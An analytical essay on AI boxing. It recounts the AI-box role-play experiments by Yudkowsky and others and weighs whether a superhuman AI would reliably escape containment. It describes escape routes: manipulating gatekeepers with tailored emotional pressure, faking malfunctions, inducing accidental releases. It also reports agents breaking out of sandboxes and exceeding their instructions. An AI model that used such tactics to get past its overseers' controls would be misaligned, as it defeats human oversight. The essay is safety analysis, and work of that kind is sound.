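# Would a superhuman AI reliably escape containment? The AI-box experiments and the limits of what they show

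## What exactly is being claimed?

AI containment, also called boxing or confinement, means limiting an AI to a closed setting from which it can affect the world only through channels its operators allow. The setting could be a computer with no network connection, a simulated world, or a program that only answers questions. People proposed containment mainly for superhuman AI, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all fields. They have argued for decades about whether any box could hold such an AI.

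In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, played a contained AI in private text chats. His opponents played the gatekeeper, who has the power to release the AI. They had resolved not to release it, but he persuaded them to do so. Writers on AI safety still cite these AI-box experiments, often as a sign that an AI which passes from human to superhuman intelligence would escape any containment and pursue its own goals. That claim goes far beyond what the games tested.

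The case for boxing an AI starts from the need to inspect it. Yudkowsky introduced his games with an imaginary dialogue in which one speaker suggests keeping the AI on sealed hardware, with a single channel to its original programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) developed the same idea in *The AGI Containment Problem* for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as a human at most mental tasks. They expected the first AGIs to be buggy experimental systems whose motives nobody yet understood. Developers would have to test them, but the tests could be dangerous because a capable enough system might tamper with the test, copy itself to other computers or persuade staff to do something rash. A container would let researchers run the tests despite these risks and trust the results.

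Nobody in this literature thought of the box as permanent. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), the same three researchers called it a tool for testing and developing AGI, and agreed with critics that it was not a long-term solution. An AI that had learned human values and helped its makers find and fix its faults (a property called corrigibility) would not need a box. They wanted one because developers were very unlikely to get those properties right on the first attempt.

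Proposals for building the box vary widely. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, lists physical isolation, narrow limits on what passes between the AI and people, periodic resets of its memory, and a virtual world where hostile intentions would become apparent first. The version in everyday use is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits the files, tools and networks a program can reach. Programmers used sandboxes for untrusted software long before they used them for AI.

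"Superhuman" needs a definition too, since a chess program is superhuman only at chess. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. His "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and his "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. His "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The claim about escape concerns something like AI++. Chalmers thought the prospects for containment much better at the earlier levels, so holding a human-level system for months is weak evidence that a box would hold a much more intelligent one. A box that fails at human level would probably fail at the higher levels too.

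### Three ways out of a box

An AI can escape containment by persuading a person to let it out. Chalmers suggested that it could describe the diseases it could cure and the lives it could save if it had access to the world. It could also deceive its operators. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), a risk analysis that breaks such a disaster into linked events, includes an AI that pretends to malfunction so that its operators temporarily switch off the containment.

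An AI can also get past a technical barrier, with no gatekeeper involved. OpenAI's agents (AI systems that take a series of actions, such as running commands, towards a goal) did this in July 2026, when they got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took a week to notice, according to *Uh oh! AI agents broke free and went on a hacking spree* in Science News Explores.

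Operators may also release an AI by choice, because a connected AI is more useful to them. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard this as the normal case now. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call the old picture of a sealed machine with suspicious guards quaint, given how eagerly companies connect their systems to the internet, email and other tools. Testers also give AIs access deliberately. In August 2026 Scientific American reported that agents had contacted real people with malicious files during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had given the agents internet access to measure the most they could do, so they had not broken out of a sandbox, although in some runs they did go beyond their instructions.

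"Escape" here means an AI acting or running outside the limits set by its operators, whether it persuaded someone to let it out or got past a technical barrier. A deliberate release is not an escape, because the operators have moved the limits themselves. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. If an AI does such good work that its owners keep granting it more access, one observer may call that persuasion and another a business decision. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, also lists wars, terrorist attacks and robot-rights activists among the possible causes of an escape, none of which requires any effort from the AI.

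### The claim in five steps

Spelled out, the claim that a superhuman AI would reliably escape has five parts:

1. The AI has goals of its own.
2. Escape would serve those goals.
3. The AI acts on that and tries to get out.
4. The attempt succeeds.
5. All this holds for nearly every superhuman AI that anyone might contain, and not just for some unlucky designs.

The first step is harder to pin down than it looks. Chalmers assumed for the sake of argument that advanced AI would have goals and desires, but conceded that this may be a sort of anthropomorphism. A weaker definition is enough here, on which a system has a goal if it steers towards some outcome and finds another path when the usual one is blocked. Such a system could break out without anyone having given it a wish for freedom. Babcock and his co-authors imagined an AGI trained only to score highly at Super Mario Brothers. Human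 players have found bugs in the game that let them run their own code, which makes it possible to reach the largest number the score field can hold, 2³¹ − 1. An AGI might find the same bugs. If the software that runs the game converts scores into a larger number format, running code on the host machine would allow a still higher score, so the AGI breaks out of that software too. Each break-out has raised its score enormously, and it is now on a server, possibly with a network connection.

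Step 1 has a weak form, in which a person sets the objective and the AI chooses only the means, and a strong form, in which the AI pursues something nobody asked for. Reports from 2026 fit the weak form. *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (Axios, 2026) looked at dozens of breaches and found that humans had defined the objective while the agents improvised the means. The weak form is enough to get an AI out of a box. But talk of an AI that leaves "to pursue its own goals" usually suggests the strong form, and evidence for the weak form should not count as evidence for the strong one.

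Step 2 rests largely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that the same instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, are useful for very different final goals. Step 3 is separate because an AI could stand to gain from escape and still never attempt it. Its values might rule escape out, it might expect to be caught, or the idea might play no part in how it works. Researchers distinguish steps 3 and 4 as propensity (how often a system does something when it has the chance) and capability (whether it can). *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) combines the two in its scale of "escape potential", where the top level requires both the "ability and drive" to break through most security.

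Chalmers wrote of a superintelligence in a virtual world that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will." He strongly endorses step 4 here, but his claim is conditional on all the earlier steps.

The AI-box experiments could also bear on step 4, but only on success by persuasion alone, because the game did not include hacking. The person playing the AI had to try to get out, so the set-up took steps 1 to 3 for granted, and a chat between two humans cannot show what a machine would want. The experiments did not test step 5 either, because it concerns the whole range of AIs that people might build and every "AI" in the chats was a human. Yudkowsky set out to test whether a mind far above ours could "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal", and he called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He and Soares now say that their case does not depend on a manipulated gatekeeper.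 They argue that any channel wide enough to make the AI useful is wide enough for harm.

People who have thought about the whole chain fall roughly into three camps. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superhuman AI would escape by default. Roman Yampolskiy agrees, and concluded in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that powerful AI systems are "uncontainable". Others, including Chalmers, think escape depends on the AI's goals and design. Chalmers put much of his hope in the values that developers give the first systems. A third group thinks AI has no drive to escape. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence supplies only the means to a goal, and that the urge to dominate comes from natural selection, which AI never went through.

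LeCun has not changed his position since. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agents in the Hugging Face attack did exactly what people had asked of them, and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He regards such failures as entirely preventable, so he does not concede step 4 for a well-built box. But he mainly disputes step 1, and a story about a persuaded gatekeeper does not address that objection.

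### How much "reliably" asks for

A single careless operator might be enough for *some* superhuman AI to get out of *some* box one day. The claim that a superhuman AI would reliably escape is much stronger, because it requires all five steps to be true at once.

Suppose someone finds each step very plausible and gives it 90 per cent. The probability of the whole chain is the probability of step 1, times the probability of step 2 given step 1, times the probability of step 3 given steps 1 and 2, and so on to the end:

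0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

The result is about 59 per cent, well short of "reliably". To be 90 per cent sure of the conclusion, the same person would need to be about 98 per cent sure of each step.

Multiplying the figures is valid only if each is conditional on the steps before it. Otherwise, five statements that are each 90 per cent likely can have a joint probability anywhere from 50 per cent, if no two are ever false together, to 90 per cent, if they are always false together. The steps here are surely correlated to some extent, since an AI with strong goals that escape would serve is presumably more likely to attempt it.

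These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured any of the five. A reader who gives each step a 99 per cent chance gets about 95 per cent for the whole chain. The method can also unfairly favour the sceptic, because almost any claim looks improbable when divided into enough steps. Adding possible routes raises the probability of step 4, however, because an AI needs only one of them to succeed. If persuasion and hacking each had an independent 50 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 75 per cent.

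### The separate claim about intelligent species

A broader claim often accompanies this one, that intelligent species tend to be overtaken by the AI they build. *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, from AI Impacts, presents a common argument for the danger, which is an analogy with other animals. Its premise is that humans dominate other animals, and have driven some of them extinct, primarily because of superior cognitive abilities. Advanced AI might then have the same relationship to humans that humans have to other animals.

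Evidence about boxes does not settle whether humans would lose their place to superhuman AI. Humans might cope even if every contained AI escaped, perhaps with the help of other AIs, and they could lose their place without any escape by voluntarily handing over one decision after another. The analogy with one animal's dominance over another also needs separate support, because that dominance is a result of evolution. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on what natural selection can explain about advanced AI, describes the optimists' reply that humans might have reason to fear an evolved intelligence from a distant galaxy, but that an intelligence they made themselves would not have passed through natural selection and need not share the vices of an evolved one.

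The word "tend" makes this a claim about many species, but we know of only one that builds AI. The evidence about any others is indirect, chiefly that we have detected no signs of other civilisations. Some people explain this by a Great Filter, meaning whatever step or steps make it very rare for dead matter to give rise to a civilisation visible across space.

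## What happened in the AI-box experiments?

The games grew out of a recurring argument. When someone suggested boxing an advanced AI, Yudkowsky would reply that a transhuman AI (his term for a superhuman one) would persuade humans to let it out. The other person would answer that no combination of words could make them do what they had firmly resolved not to do.

In the essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), Yudkowsky recalled that he eventually offered to play the AI himself, since neither side had a superhuman AI to test. If a human could talk his way out, the other person had been wrong to feel so sure that a superhuman AI could be contained.

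Yudkowsky aimed the experiment specifically at people who planned to rely on a box and could not imagine being convinced against their will. He wrote in a mailing-list message of 7 July 2002 that the point was "to show that they are wrong".

### The two games of 2002

The first gatekeeper was Nathan Russell. According to a blog post, *AI in a Box Experiment*, he was a student who had emailed Yudkowsky to say he could not see how mere words from a computer could change someone's mind. They played in March 2002 in a private chat channel. Yudkowsky promised to pay Russell $10 if Russell had not let him out of the box by the end. Russell could make any resolution he liked beforehand, but he had to talk for at least two hours. He let Yudkowsky out.

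David McFadzean, who was better known in the same circle, played in July. He remembered Russell's defeat but did not regard it as proof, and he still thought nothing could persuade him. Yudkowsky asked whether even a transhuman AI would fail. McFadzean thought about it seriously and said he could not imagine anything it could say that would work, so they bet 20 dollars. He held out past the two hours, but he eventually released Yudkowsky too. The game lasted about four hours, Yudkowsky later told a correspondent.

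Yudkowsky announced both results in *AI-Box Experiments* (2002) on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. Hal Finney, a reader, was impressed but wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been. They had said they were firm, but he asked what they had imagined would happen if they changed their minds. He suggested that future gatekeepers first hold a public conversation in which others could question them and give them reasons to keep the box shut. Yudkowsky liked the idea and added it to his web page as a recommendation. Russell and McFadzean had already played by then, and outsiders have little beyond the players' word for how determined the two men were.

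### The rules and the reasons for them

The players in 2002 agreed on only two rules, secrecy and the two-hour minimum. After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote the longer protocol that people now associate with the experiment, as a guide for later games. He said he had voluntarily followed the AI player's half of it in both games, and wished he had thought to specify the gatekeeper's half.

Yudkowsky designed most of the rules around the two statements in dispute. His own was that a transhuman AI could win a person over by text alone. The AI player may therefore promise the gatekeeper anything within the story, but may not offer real money or make real threats. He wrote that bribes and hired thugs would be "creative solutions" but would test something else. The only real stake is a sum agreed in advance, which the AI player pays if the gatekeeper keeps the AI in the box.

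The gatekeeper must also release the AI voluntarily. The AI player does not win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question. Getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint for a nanotechnology factory does not count either, even if a real AI could obviously use the factory to escape.

The opposing claim was that no AI could persuade a person who had made up their mind. A gatekeeper who turned away from the screen and listened to music for two hours would not test this claim, so the gatekeeper must keep talking for an agreed minimum time. Yudkowsky recommended at least two hours because typing is slow. During that time, the gatekeeper cannot threaten to destroy the AI's hardware as soon as it asks to be freed, but can refuse for any reason or none, and can even drop out of character. After the minimum time, the AI player can continue only as long as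 the gatekeeper is willing to listen.

The AI player also decides the results of any test inside the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can reply "here it is", and both must then treat the cure as real. The gatekeeper cannot announce that the cure killed all the patients. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can declare the week over. Without these rules, a gatekeeper could get out of the conversation by demanding things that nobody can simulate. The AI player also chooses what an inspection of the AI's source code shows, because Yudkowsky assumed that the AI could rewrite its code and disguise its thoughts. The gatekeeper can still ignore all of this and refuse to release the AI.

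There is only one gatekeeper, who has both the power and the recognised right to release the AI. The gatekeeper may not consult friends or insist that the AI address a committee. Yudkowsky conceded that a real AI under lax security might escape by persuading a night janitor with a phone, but he was not asking about that. He listed games with committees, and games that the AI could win by trickery, as variants for other people to try.

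The AI player may lie, because a real gatekeeper would have no way of knowing whether an AI was honest. Yudkowsky extended this to the players themselves, so even a phone call outside the game to vouch for the AI's honesty might be another tactic. One list member, Michael Wiik, thought this made the whole exercise ridiculous, since the AI player's agreement to the protocol could be the first lie. Yudkowsky replied that the gatekeeper has the final say on what breaks the rules, and that the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper announces the release, so the AI player cannot cheat without the gatekeeper's consent. "If you can get consent, that shows something in itself," he added. His answer does not cover the possibility that both players agree to misreport a game.

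Under the best-known rule, neither player may reveal anything but the outcome unless both agree. This lets them use trickery or sheer obstinacy without fear of embarrassment afterwards. It also stops readers from going through a transcript and claiming they would never have fallen for it. Yudkowsky wrote on 9 July 2002 that as long as supporters of boxing did not know what had happened to the gatekeeper, they would find it harder to convince themselves that it could not happen to them.

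Yudkowsky explained that the experiments, unlike role-playing games, were not meant to give both sides a fair chance of winning, and that it would have been a perfectly good answer if the AI player had turned out to have no chance.

### Three more games, for thousands of dollars

At first Yudkowsky played only people who advocated boxing a transhuman AI and who said they could not imagine how it would persuade them. Then people offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to release the AI. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* he admitted that these challengers seemed curious rather than sincerely convinced, but the money tempted him. He checked that they could afford to lose it and played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two. He gave no names, dates or exact stakes.

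In 2002 a gatekeeper who held out gained 10 or 20 dollars, while in the later games a gatekeeper who gave in stood to lose thousands. Yudkowsky won both of the low-stakes games and one of the three high-stakes ones. Five games are too few to establish that people resist better when giving in costs them more. Even if the stakes made no difference, three wins spread at random among five games would include both low-stakes games 30 per cent of the time. The later gatekeepers also differed from the first two in what they believed about boxing.

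He stopped after the second defeat. "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose," he wrote. He had made a desperate effort and lost anyway, and it wrecked him for that day and the next.

Yudkowsky has given one hint about his method. When users of Hacker News, a technology forum, pressed him, he replied that there was no clever trick and wrote, "I just did it the hard way". He said he had not bribed anyone. He also dismissed two popular guesses, that he had threatened to destroy the world or had promised the gatekeeper a trillion dollars, because a gatekeeper could keep saying no to either.

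### Games by other players

Justin Corwin played the longest known series, 26 games. According to *AI Boxing (Containment)*, he won many but not all of them. Unlike Yudkowsky, he set no time limit, and he approached his subjects instead of having them come to him.

Most of the other published games come from LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded. A member called Tuxedage played the AI in January 2013 and lost, but came away believing that winning was much easier than most people assumed. That September, his post *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013) reported one win on each side of the game. He held out as gatekeeper against Fjoelsvider, and he persuaded SoundLogic when playing the AI. He had tightened the rules to stop gatekeepers from typing "k" after every message or browsing other sites during play. Another member read the log of the SoundLogic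 game and confirmed that the players had followed the rules.

Tuxedage would not release his logs but described his general approach. He prepared a script, controlled the pace, and relied more on emotional pressure tailored to the person than on argument. He doubted that any easy trigger works on everyone. When asked later, SoundLogic said the decision no longer seemed right and compared the experience to going through a "phase" of wanting to let the AI out.

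Tuxedage then received many more challenges and accepted the two highest bids, at $300 for a game and $750 for a win. *AI Box Experiment Update #3* reports that he lost both games. The first gatekeeper, Alexei, had negotiated a rule change that let him, rather than the AI player, decide the facts of the imaginary world. Alexei also had to leave as soon as the two and a half hours were up. He later thought he would have lost under the original rules. The second gatekeeper, who was anonymous, held out for five hours, having studied Tuxedage's earlier posts and used them to set traps and to recognise his main tactic just in time.

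Before these two games, Tuxedage put his chances of winning at 90 and 85 per cent, while the gatekeepers put them at 2 per cent and under 1 per cent. Both gatekeepers said afterwards that they had come close to giving in, and that he would beat an average person most of the time. Tuxedage was less sure. He wondered whether his earlier win had been luck, and whether people who had paid 300 dollars for a game were inclined to believe they had faced a formidable opponent.

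*How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) gives the fullest account of a win, and pinkgothic published the log with the gatekeeper's consent. The gatekeeper, Tarwedge, was a regular role-playing partner. Before the game, he thought pinkgothic had no chance of persuading him and a real AI had a 25 per cent chance. Afterwards, he raised his estimate for a real AI to 90 per cent. Broadly, pinkgothic appealed to his compassion for a thinking being that suffered from its confinement.

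In this game, Tarwedge forgot to check the clock and gave in after two hours and 32 minutes, two minutes after pinkgothic was due to concede. Yudkowsky's protocol allows a conversation to run over, so the win arguably stands. Tarwedge's computer also restarted during play, and the two players rebuilt the missing part of the log from memory. A third person reviewed the session and accepted the win, but thought Tarwedge may have been more trusting because the players had agreed beforehand that competent people had built the AI. pinkgothic, who had expected to lose, attributed the result more to chance than to skill.

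*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024) describes the most recent published defeat of a gatekeeper. The gatekeeper, a LessWrong member called datawitch, had at first dismissed the challenge because losing seemed impossible, but played against a housemate, Ra, and released Ra after about four hours. They played for no money, kept the conversation secret, and did not announce the game publicly in advance, though datawitch had told a few friends. Several readers were unconvinced and offered to play gatekeeper themselves. One was willing to bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody could persuade him to release the AI, and predicted that nobody would take the bet.

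The table lists these games and a few that players mentioned only in passing. If the players gave no date for a game, the table uses the date of the report.

| Date | AI player | Gatekeeper | Did the gatekeeper release the AI? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | Justin Corwin | 26 people he approached | Yes in many games, not in all | *AI Boxing (Containment)* |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage | Another LessWrong member | No | Tuxedage |
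| September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | No | Tuxedage |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | Yes | Tuxedage |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | No | Tuxedage |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | No | Tuxedage |
| By mid-2014 | Khoth | Not named | No | Comments on pinkgothic's post |
| 2015 | pinkgothic | Tarwedge | Yes | pinkgothic |
| About 2015 | A friend of the gatekeeper | A LessWrong commenter | No, "with ease" | Comments on datawitch's post |
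| 2024 | Ra | datawitch | Yes | datawitch |
| Not given | Not named | Another commenter | No | Comments on datawitch's post |

Excluding Corwin's series, the gatekeeper released the AI in three of these ten games. This is not a reliable success rate, because there is no complete register of games. Yudkowsky had suggested that players publish their agreement on a public forum beforehand, which would have created a register if everyone had done it. Instead, people mostly decide after a game whether to write about it. Most people expect the gatekeeper to win, and one commenter on datawitch's post suspected that many such wins go unreported for that reason. Tuxedage wrote in 2013 that a great many games had been played and that the AI player rarely won.

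Even the known players' records have gaps. Tuxedage reported three wins and three losses, one more win than the table shows. A reader of his posts remembered a series in which everyone released the AI except one devout Christian, who thought artificial intelligence immoral and refused to discuss it past a certain point. Another reader traced the story to a mailing-list message from July 2002. The story may describe Corwin's games, but the first reader called his or her own memory "extremely fallible". Yudkowsky's page still lists only his two wins from 2002 because he never got around to adding his other three games.

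## What can those games tell us about a real superhuman AI?

The games are most useful as evidence against the claim that provoked them, that nothing a computer said could persuade a person to release it. Nathan Russell and David McFadzean had both doubted that anything a computer said could make them open the box, and both opened it. If they reported honestly, they were wrong about themselves, and one such case is enough to refute the claim. People who say they cannot imagine giving in have looked for an argument that would move them and found none. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky replied that such a person's brain is "running a search that hasn't yet turned up a path". A laboratory that relies on one firm employee is relying on the same kind of self-knowledge.

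Many readers have concluded that if a human can talk his way out, a superhuman AI should do at least as well. In 2016 Babcock and colleagues cited the games and inferred that, past some level of intelligence, developers should not let an untrusted AGI hold two-way conversations, and that at a still higher level they should handle even its log files with great care. datawitch, who lost as gatekeeper in 2024, argued more cautiously that wins by such heavily handicapped AI players are at least weak evidence that a superintelligence could talk its way out.

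### From a human persuader to a superhuman one

If a human player can talk their way out, the argument goes, a superhuman AI could too. This assumes that persuasion keeps improving with intelligence and that real gatekeepers resemble the people who played them in the games.

Part of the first premise follows from the definition of a superhuman AI, which would very probably argue at least as well as Yudkowsky. But that implies only that the AI would win at least about as often as he did under similar conditions. To win reliably, it would need extra skill to keep improving its chances well beyond the human level, and in some contests it does not. At noughts and crosses, even a perfect player cannot beat a careful child, who can always force a draw. In chess, however, it turned out to be possible to play far better than the best humans.

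Some gatekeepers let the AI out even though they could have kept typing "no". This is evidence against the idea that a guard who can always refuse is safe however clever the AI is. The games do not show how much more persuasive than Yudkowsky a superhuman AI could be. The text channel also limits the AI. No intelligence could do much with a one-letter message, so there must be some amount of text below which being cleverer does not help. Nobody knows what that amount is for a guard who is free to stop reading.

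Experiments on AI persuasion point to real but limited gains. In a study that Clark summarised in *Import AI 462* (2026), AI out-argued elite debaters and professional canvassers, but its edge over coached debaters vanished when it had to write at human speed and length. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a tenfold increase in model scale was associated with only about 1.6 percentage points more persuasion, and differences in later training could have a larger effect. However, scale is a poor proxy for intelligence, and changing a stranger's view on a policy is a different task from persuading a guard to break a resolution.

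A success rate of 60 per cent also has two possible explanations. Every gatekeeper may have had a 60 per cent chance of giving in, in which case a better persuader would presumably raise the figure for all of them. Or six people in ten may have a weak point that a skilled talker can find, while the other four have none, in which case a better persuader might gain nothing. The devout Christian in the half-remembered story, who refused to discuss artificial intelligence past a certain point, would then be one of the four. Each of Yudkowsky's gatekeepers played him only once, so his games cannot show which explanation is right.

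As for the second premise, a laboratory would have more choice of gatekeepers than Yudkowsky had. Babcock and colleagues noted in their 2017 guidelines that very few people need to deal directly with an AGI, so the laboratory can screen and train them carefully. No player in the known games had that kind of training. Babcock and colleagues also warn that an employee might release the AGI deliberately, for ideological reasons, so a real gatekeeper could also be worse than the volunteers.

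### How much five games can show

Yudkowsky won three games out of five, or 60 per cent. The usual way to express the uncertainty is an exact 95 per cent interval, which covers the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. If *p* is the true rate, the lower end is the value at which three or more wins in five would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time:

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.147

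The upper end is the value at which three or fewer wins would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time:

1 − 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) − *p*⁵ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.947

The interval therefore runs from about 15 to 95 per cent. His record is consistent with winning about one game in seven or with hardly ever losing. The calculation assumes that he planned to play five games, but he stopped after his second defeat. If he had planned to stop then, the interval would be about 19 to 95 per cent, which is hardly more informative.

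Even so, if the reports are accurate, five games are enough to show that Yudkowsky's chances against these particular people were well above 1 per cent. If gatekeepers gave in only one time in a hundred, he would win three or more games in only about one of every 100,000 sets of five games.

The five games were not a fair sample, although this arithmetic treats them as one. The 2002 gatekeepers played because they were confident they could not lose, and people that confident may prepare less than others. The later ones came forward with money. The two high bidders who beat Tuxedage were probably also unusually keen to win. Justin Corwin avoided one kind of self-selection by approaching 26 people himself. His series would be the most useful if he had published a count of wins and losses and explained how he chose his subjects. The AI players also selected themselves, so Yudkowsky's success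 rate does not represent that of humans in general.

The gatekeeper who released Yudkowsky in the first high-stakes game has since explained that he intended to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. His account suggests that this game, the only high-stakes one Yudkowsky won, was effectively another low-stakes win. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason outside the game to win. He also still supports boxing where it makes sense, so the chat did not convince him that boxes are useless.

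Real guards would not necessarily hold out just because they had far more at stake than a few thousand dollars. The bet rewarded gatekeepers for refusing even if they had come to believe that, within the story, releasing the AI was right. A real guard who came to believe that release was right would have no such reason to refuse, and might think that people were dying because the AI was still confined. In that respect, a game with no money at stake, played by someone who takes the story seriously, may be closer to the real case than a game for $5,000.

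Play-acting also has opposing effects on whether a gatekeeper gives in. Every gatekeeper knew that there was no AI at the other end and that typing the words of release would harm nobody. Some may have given in because the story seemed to call for it. But the AI player's promises were just as unreal, so an offer to cure cancer, for example, would have tempted gatekeepers very little.

Selective reporting affects both the games and the retellings. Apart from Yudkowsky's and Corwin's games, the gatekeeper released the AI in three of ten games that players mentioned publicly. Nobody knows what proportion of games went unreported. If players wrote up every release but only one in ten of the games in which the gatekeeper held out, there would have been 73 games in total, with the AI released in about 4 per cent of them.

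Writers who retell the story tend to leave out Yudkowsky's losses. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* says he was "often able" to convince the gatekeepers but gives no numbers. The Spectator's September 2025 article *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* mentions at least two releases and no losses. It also says the AI had "only two hours", although two hours was the minimum and McFadzean held out for about four.

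In a recent account, a footnote on the companion site to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky describes a single game, which he won. In that version, the gatekeeper bet $20, Yudkowsky bet nothing, and the gatekeeper paid after losing. On his 2002 page, Yudkowsky would have paid the $10 or $20 if he lost, and the gatekeepers had no money at risk. The sum is trivial, but who stood to lose it affects how surprising the result is, because it is easier to give up a possible $20 than to hand over one's own.

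### Whom the rules favour

Some differences between Yudkowsky's rules and real containment help the AI player in the game, and others help the gatekeeper. The table sorts the main differences by which side they help.

| In the game | With a real superhuman AI | Who benefits in the game |
|---|---|---|
| The gatekeeper has to keep talking for a minimum time | A guard could stop reading at any moment | AI player |
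| One person decides alone | The laboratory could require several people to agree | AI player |
| The AI player decides what every test shows | Staff could run tests that the AI does not control | AI player |
| The AI player can invent the AI's history | Staff would know something about how they built it | AI player |
| Releasing the AI harms nobody | Releasing the AI could be a disaster | AI player |
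| A human plays the AI | The AI could be a far better persuader | Gatekeeper |
| Only a knowing, voluntary release counts | A trick or an accident would do just as well | Gatekeeper |
| The AI player can offer nothing real | The AI could offer money, inventions or cures | Gatekeeper |
| The conversation lasts a few hours | The AI could try for months | Gatekeeper |

Of the rules that favor the AI player, the one against walking away probably matters most. A real laboratory could let its guards end any conversation that made them uneasy, and could tell them to do so at the first mention of release.

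Requiring several people to agree to a release could also help. If three gatekeepers would each give in 60 per cent of the time, independently, all three would agree only about 22 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). A clever AI might break that independence by using one gatekeeper to influence another. But colleagues who watch each other for signs of manipulation might be harder to persuade than three people on their own. None of the games in the earlier table used a committee.

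Independent tests would remove another advantage, because a real team could give a supposed cure to another laboratory before anyone discussed release. This protects the team only if people can understand what they are testing, which becomes less likely as the AI's work gets further beyond them.

A real AI would have advantages that no human player could imitate. Earlier versions of *AI Boxing (Containment)* suggested that an AI might predict a disaster, wait for it to happen, and then claim that it could have prevented the disaster if it had been free. A human player can declare that such a prediction has come true, but a gatekeeper could dismiss that much more easily than a correct warning about a real earthquake.

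The AI could also study its gatekeeper. Tuxedage tailored emotional pressure to the opponent, and a superhuman AI might do this far better. Its advantage would depend partly on the operators, because a boxed AI knows only what they have let in and what it can learn from conversations. A gatekeeper who never discusses private matters with the AI gives it less personal information to use.

More time would probably help the AI too, by giving it more chances to find an approach that works, but its guards would also be more likely to catch it in a lie. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people complied less over repeated interactions once they had found the AI unreliable. An AI could avoid that problem by telling the truth for months and lying only once, at the end.

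Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly releases it, but getting someone to release it by accident may be easier. Babcock and colleagues warned that the actions that free an AI can look harmless, especially to people who don't understand the technical significance of plugging something in. They noted that nobody had yet explored how an AI might get people to open a container by accident. A gatekeeper who would win every one of Yudkowsky's games could still release an AI this way.

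Nobody has measured how large any of these differences is, so we can't convert the success rate in the games into one for a real AI, or even tell which would be higher. The danger may well be greater than the games suggest if the laboratory is careless. It might be smaller if the laboratory uses short messages, several trained guards and outside tests, at least for an AI only somewhat better at persuasion than the best humans.

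### The argument over secrecy

Readers have complained since 2002 that the transcripts are unpublished. Yudkowsky answered curtly on his page, "Learn to respect the unknown unknowns." He has a sound point, because publishing the winning argument could give people false confidence. Someone who reads a transcript and thinks "that would not have worked on me" may be right, but the AI player wrote those words for another person. A player who had prepared for this reader would have written something else.

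Privacy also changes what happens in the game. After losing, datawitch stood by the secrecy rule and said the conversation would have gone differently without an expectation of privacy. A gatekeeper who knows the log will go online has a strong reason to hold out, if only to avoid looking foolish. The AI player may not want to be publicly known for the cruelty or flattery that might win. If players had to publish their games, some of the most persuasive ones might never take place.

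Outsiders cannot check what persuaded the gatekeeper. Fraud is not a very good explanation of Yudkowsky's wins, because if he had needed the gatekeeper's collusion, it would have been odd for him to accept two more games for thousands of dollars and lose them. It is harder to tell whether the winning appeal would work outside a game. For instance, an AI player might point out that a reported release would make people take the dangers of AI more seriously. A gatekeeper who already worried about those dangers could give in for that reason, which no guard of a real AI would have.

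People could disagree about whether an appeal to good publicity would break the rule against real-world offers, and without the logs nobody else can tell how Yudkowsky interpreted that rule.

pinkgothic's published game shows what openness can add, since readers can judge for themselves how much the win depended on the agreed background story. One of those readers might be designing a containment procedure. When Babcock and colleagues credited the experiment and a replication with providing data about the strategies an AGI might use, they also noted that nobody had explored countermeasures. A laboratory can hardly train its guards against tactics that the only people who know them will not describe.

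A compromise would be to let a trusted person read the log and publicly answer a few fixed questions, such as whether the AI player offered anything outside the game and whether the gatekeeper gave in partly to spread a message about AI. Third parties reviewed Tuxedage's and pinkgothic's wins, but they mainly checked that the players had followed the rules.

Yudkowsky called the results anecdotal, and wrote on his 2002 page that whether anecdotal evidence is better than none is "between you and your philosophy of science". An anecdote can reasonably change someone's mind, but how much it should depends on how likely the same story would be if the claim were false.

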